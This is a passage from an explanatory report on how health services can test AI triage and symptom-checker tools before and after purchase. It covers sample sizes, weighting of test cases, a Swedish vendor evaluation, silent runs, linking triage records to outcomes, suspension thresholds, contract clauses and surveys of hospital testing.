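| Miss rate below 1%, one miss allowed | 473 | 23,650 |
| Sensitivity near 90%, to within 5 points | 138 | 6,900 |
| Sensitivity near 90%, to within 3 points | 384 | 19,200 |
| Sensitivity near 90%, to within 2 points | 864 | 43,200 |

The 8,671 triages in the 2017 pilots would have included about 173 emergencies at this rate, divided among four products.

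If a test allows no misses, a tool that misses only one emergency in 500 would still fail it 45% of the time. Such a test mainly suits products whose sellers claim near perfection, as Babylon did in 2016 when it described its product as 100% safe. For most products, estimating sensitivity is more useful.

If the buyer cannot trace one user in five, the number of triages needed rises from 19,200 to 24,000. Measuring the tool's sensitivity for people over 75 to within three points takes 76,800 triages if they account for a quarter of the emergencies.

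### Adding extra emergencies

A buyer can test fewer cases by choosing the mix. A test with 384 emergencies and 384 other cases uses 768 cases instead of 19,200 and estimates sensitivity just as precisely.

The mix distorts every figure that depends on how common emergencies are, such as the positive predictive value. The buyer can correct for this by counting each non-emergency in the test 49 times, so that the 384 in the test match the 18,816 among 19,200 real users. But the weighting also multiplies the uncertainty. If the tool has a specificity of 85%, a test with only 384 non-emergencies measures it to within about 3.6 percentage points, so the number of false alarms among the real users could be from about 2,150 to 3,490. Using 1,500 non-emergencies would about halve that range, and the test would need fewer than 1,900 cases in total.

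Weighting cannot correct for a bad choice of emergencies. If the testers pick only classic heart attacks, the sensitivity will come out too high, and if they pick only cases that someone has already misjudged, it may come out too low. The safest choice is a random sample of the emergencies in the service's own records.

### A Swedish test built from reported errors

Ilicki and colleagues tested a symptom checker on real cases in which patients had received faulty telephone advice. Swedish healthcare providers must report to the national health inspectorate any event that caused, or could have caused, serious harm. The researchers collected 146 reports of such advice from 2010 to March 2021 and discarded 77, mostly because they held too little information. They turned the other 69 into vignettes and had seven doctors enter each one into the symptom checker, making 483 entries. After removing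 93 entries that did not match the vignette or came from vignettes too vague to test, they reported an accuracy of 91% and a safety score of 94%.

Platform24, Ilicki's employer, was testing its own product against a reference standard that favoured it. The standard was the protocol that Swedish nurses use for telephone triage. The company had built the software's rules on that protocol, and three of the authors decided which level of urgency it gave to each vignette. The score therefore mostly measures how faithfully the software follows the protocol. If the protocol is wrong about a symptom, the software can make the same error without lowering its score.

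The case mix also made the tool look more accurate. Under the protocol, 46 of the 64 vignettes in the final analysis needed immediate care. A tool that told everyone to seek care immediately would have been right in 75% of the entries. Ilicki and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate sensitivity or specificity from these vignettes, and that the scores do not apply to the system as a whole.

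The 390 entries also provide less evidence than 390 separate cases would, because they repeat the same 64 case vignettes. All 25 under-triaged entries came from four of them, so the software under-triaged 6% of cases. The 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 15%, much wider than the published margin. A buyer planning a test should therefore pay for more cases before paying for more people to enter each one.

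The test found faults the company could fix. In two vignettes, the software didn't ask a question it should have. The other two described children with great thirst or frequent urination, which can be the first signs of diabetes. The company had deliberately set the software to advise an assessment within 24 hours, rather than a few hours, if the child had no other warning signs. An independent doctor might accept or reject that choice, and a buyer would want to know about it. Reported errors make good hard test cases, as long as the buyer keeps their results separate from the average.

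### Clinicians to judge and lay people to type

The buyer needs clinicians with no stake in the product to set the reference standard. At least three should judge each case separately, before they see the software's advice, and record where they disagree. At five minutes a case, three doctors could judge 768 cases in a combined 192 hours, or about five weeks of one person's working time.

People without medical training should type in the symptoms. Even the seven Swedish doctors strayed from the script in 58 of the 448 entries for usable vignettes, or 13%. One added a sudden weakness in the arm, which raised the urgency to immediate. Ilicki and colleagues removed these entries because they no longer tested the intended case. That was reasonable for checking the rules, but a buyer should keep them because patients will make similar mistakes. Having three lay people enter each of the 768 cases,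 at ten minutes per entry, would take 384 hours.

Some evidence suggests that people describe symptoms poorly if they have never had them, so a buyer who uses lay testers also has to try the tool on people who are ill.

### Running the tool silently

The buyer can then try the tool on its own patients in the "silent mode" that NICE suggests. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that began this way. The team used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case.

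Silent running is simple for X-rays and for written requests to a GP, because the software can process them without any effort from the patient. With a symptom checker, patients would have to answer its questions and then, without seeing its advice, go through the usual triage by phone or at a desk. The buyer also has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden result is "emergency" and the nurse has told the patient to wait. Somebody should probably check those patients at once for their safety, although the run would then not be completely silent.

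A silent run shows how the tool copes with the cases that arrive and with the local computer systems. It cannot establish whether the tool saves staff time or changes their decisions, because nobody acts on the results, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out. A supplier may also present a silent run as proof without giving much detail. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, reports that researchers use different names for such trials, report them differently and have no formal guidance to follow. A buyer should ask how many cases a run covered, which version of the tool it tested and who worked out the results.

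### Linking triage to what happened next

A panel or nurse can't tell the buyer what happened to the patient afterwards, so the buyer has to link each triage record to later hospital visits and deaths. The Yorkshire study of 111 calls did this for 40,261 adults, using call, GP, hospital and death registration records. It included 1,200 deaths and cases of organ support, enough to measure sensitivity to within 2.5 percentage points. Linked records also let researchers check the effect of repeat calls. Some people phoned several times as they got worse, but using each person's last call before the outcome raised sensitivity only from 74% to 77%.

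A buyer can also use linked records to find possible mistakes. Lewis and colleagues identified 289,748 patients who went to an emergency department after NHS 111 had advised self-care or primary care. At the admission rate they reported, hospitals admitted about 107,000 of them. Most of those admissions may have been unrelated to bad advice, but a panel could review a random sample of a few hundred to estimate how many were related.

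To link records, the buyer needs an identifier for each user, such as an NHS number, which anonymous use does not provide. It also needs legal permission and staff who can handle hospital data. It should settle all three before launch.

### The power to switch it off

A test result is of little use to a buyer that cannot stop using the product. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends setting thresholds in advance that trigger a pause and an investigation, and returning the tool to use only after repairs. This approach also suits triage, and a buyer can work out what effect a threshold would have.

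If a service sees 100 emergencies a month and its tool is known to miss 10% of them, the buyer could suspend the tool in any month with 17 or more misses. If the miss rate stays at 10%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 2% of months, or roughly once in four years. If an update doubles the miss rate to 20%, the rule has an 81% chance of catching it in the first month. A practice with one emergency a week would take about two years to see 100, so it could not use such a rule on its own.

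The buyer also needs a working alternative to the tool. If it has already dismissed the call handlers the tool replaced, it may keep a faulty tool running because it has no other way to answer patients.

### Contract terms

A supplier can block most of this testing if the contract allows it. The European Commission's clauses cover much of what a buyer needs, but a buyer of triage software would want additional terms.

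| Subject | European Commission's clauses | What a buyer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and data | Supplier tests the system in the buyer's own environment on request; live access to its logs is optional | Compulsory access, in a form the buyer can link to patient records |
| New versions | Updated documents after a "substantial modification"; an audit once a year or after such a change | Notice before every change, with time to rerun the test |
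| Publication | Buyer may publish the conclusions of its audit | The right to publish full results, naming product and version |
| Incidents | Supplier must have procedures for reporting serious incidents | A deadline for telling every customer |
| Faults | Supplier must correct them within a reasonable time set by the buyer | The right to suspend use and payment meanwhile |

The term "substantial modification" excludes changes that the supplier planned in its original assessment, so it could miss routine updates to a language model that alter its advice. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document, not its official position, and offers a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. According to Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, most purchases are likely to fall under the lighter version, which by default has no terms on audit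 or corrective action.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that health systems secure access to version histories and audit logs, and the right to return to an earlier version where feasible. It adds that proper oversight may not require access to the source code, which should make the terms easier for suppliers to accept. NHS England's buyer's guidance, *Can you ensure a commercially and legally robust contract for your organisation*, is less detailed. It advises that contracts be as open as possible and warns that confidentiality clauses can harm public trust, but it does not mention new versions or the right to publish test results.

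US law partly protects a customer's freedom to publish. Under *§ 170.403 Communications* in the eCFR, developers of certified health software may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience of using it, and may not enforce a contract that does so. Customers can always report hazards to government agencies. A developer can still restrict people from sharing what they learn while helping to test a product before its release. The rule also covers only developers in the certification programme, which the developer of a separate symptom checker may not have joined.

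Inera, the company that runs shared digital services for the Swedish regions, explains in its *Manual för felsökning och återkoppling* (2023) how care providers should investigate and report suspected triage errors in Platform24. Staff compare the advice with the national protocol, then check the patient's original answers to see whether the software failed to ask about a symptom or the patient failed to report it. If the software seems to be at fault, they send Platform24 a link to the case, the urgency the software assigned, the urgency they expected and their clinical reasons.

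This routine takes far less guesswork than a complaint without the patient's answers, and it works only because the provider can see those answers. But it can't resolve every error. In one example, a patient said during triage that they had no trouble swallowing, then told staff in a chat that swallowing was hard. According to Inera, nobody can reliably work out afterwards why a patient chose the wrong answer. The routine also starts only when a staff member notices something.

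### Who can do this

McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, describes a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota that used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients at risk of getting worse. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.

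The headline figure looked better a year later. According to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, including hospitals that checked only a few of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Checked any models | Checked all or most | Did not know |
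|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

About one in seven hospitals could not say whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, although the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's technology. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that a third of the hospitals that used models did none of the three checks for most of them.

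Larger and richer hospitals were more likely to test AI models, as were members of hospital groups and hospitals that had built their own models. Nong pointed out that poorer and rural hospitals tend to buy off-the-shelf products, which developers may have designed for quite different patients. These hospitals therefore had the most reason to test but were the least likely to do so. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several explanations that Nong's team suggested, including cost, a lack of technical skill and the belief that nobody required testing.

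These surveys probably overstate how much testing hospitals really do. Only about half of hospitals replied, they described their own conduct, and an "evaluation" could mean 20 cases or 20,000. The models were also mostly risk scores used by hospital staff, while products that talk to patients are spreading quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 32% of hospitals had a chatbot for patients in 2025. Of those, 83% relied solely on sources other than the company that supplied their patient records system, so they could not count on that company to have checked the chatbot.

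The surveys give no costs, but a rough estimate from the tasks above is that judging and entering 768 cases would take under 600 hours, or less than four months of one person's time. That is too much for a GP practice but small for a national service. The commissioners of the Ipsos MORI evaluation had offered £250,000 for a study that left out the symptom checker's accuracy. The data permissions, record linkage and specialist staff are the expensive parts, and they cost much the same whether one buyer uses the results or many do.

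It makes sense for buyers to share test collections. The imaging comparisons in London and at WHO each ran many products on one protected collection. Parts of a shared service for other products exist in Britain. In February 2024 the Department of Health and Social Care ordered "AI Lab Evaluation Services" from the University of Edinburgh's commercial arm (*DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)*, 2024). After a safety investigation into lung cancers missed on chest X-rays, the Royal College of Radiologists took on the task of writing guidance for independent benchmarking of AI. Triage has no equivalent of London's collection of eye images. To build one, the NHS could draw cases from 111 records, link them to hospital outcomes and keep them away from suppliers.

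### Does testing delay useful tools?

Suppliers and some clinicians object that this testing keeps good products from patients. The UK government report on the evidence given to the National Commission records the worry that too much regulation slows access and burdens developers and healthcare providers. Delay can harm patients. If the present service misses 20% of 2,000 emergencies a month and a new tool would miss 10%, every month of delay means 200 more missed emergencies. But if the tool would miss 30%, launching it a month early also means 200 more. Those who object are assuming that the tool is better than the present service, which is what the test is meant to find out.

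Much of the delay comes from testing at small sites. A practice with 50 online triages a day would need more than a year to reach 19,200, while forty such practices would need ten days. NHS 111 online had about 660,000 sessions a month in 2024, or more than 19,200 a day. Follow-up takes longer, since a hospital admission or death may come weeks after the triage, but a pooled test could finish within a few months if the data permissions were already in place.

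A drawback of pooling is that a result from one population may not hold in another, as the tuberculosis programmes found with their thresholds. A buyer with unusual patients could add a smaller local test. Including 138 emergencies would let it estimate the tool's sensitivity in those patients to within five percentage points, which is enough to notice a large drop.

Buying a tool in stages can let the buyer test it while still reaching patients who would otherwise get no triage, such as callers who hang up. The buyer could start with a silent run, then let the tool collect information for a clinician who reads every case, and allow it to advise patients directly only after it meets the accuracy level in the contract. Small suppliers need income during testing, so the buyer should pay for each stage. If practices also start in random order, the buyer gets a comparison group and can cancel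 the later stages without having to rebuild its previous service.
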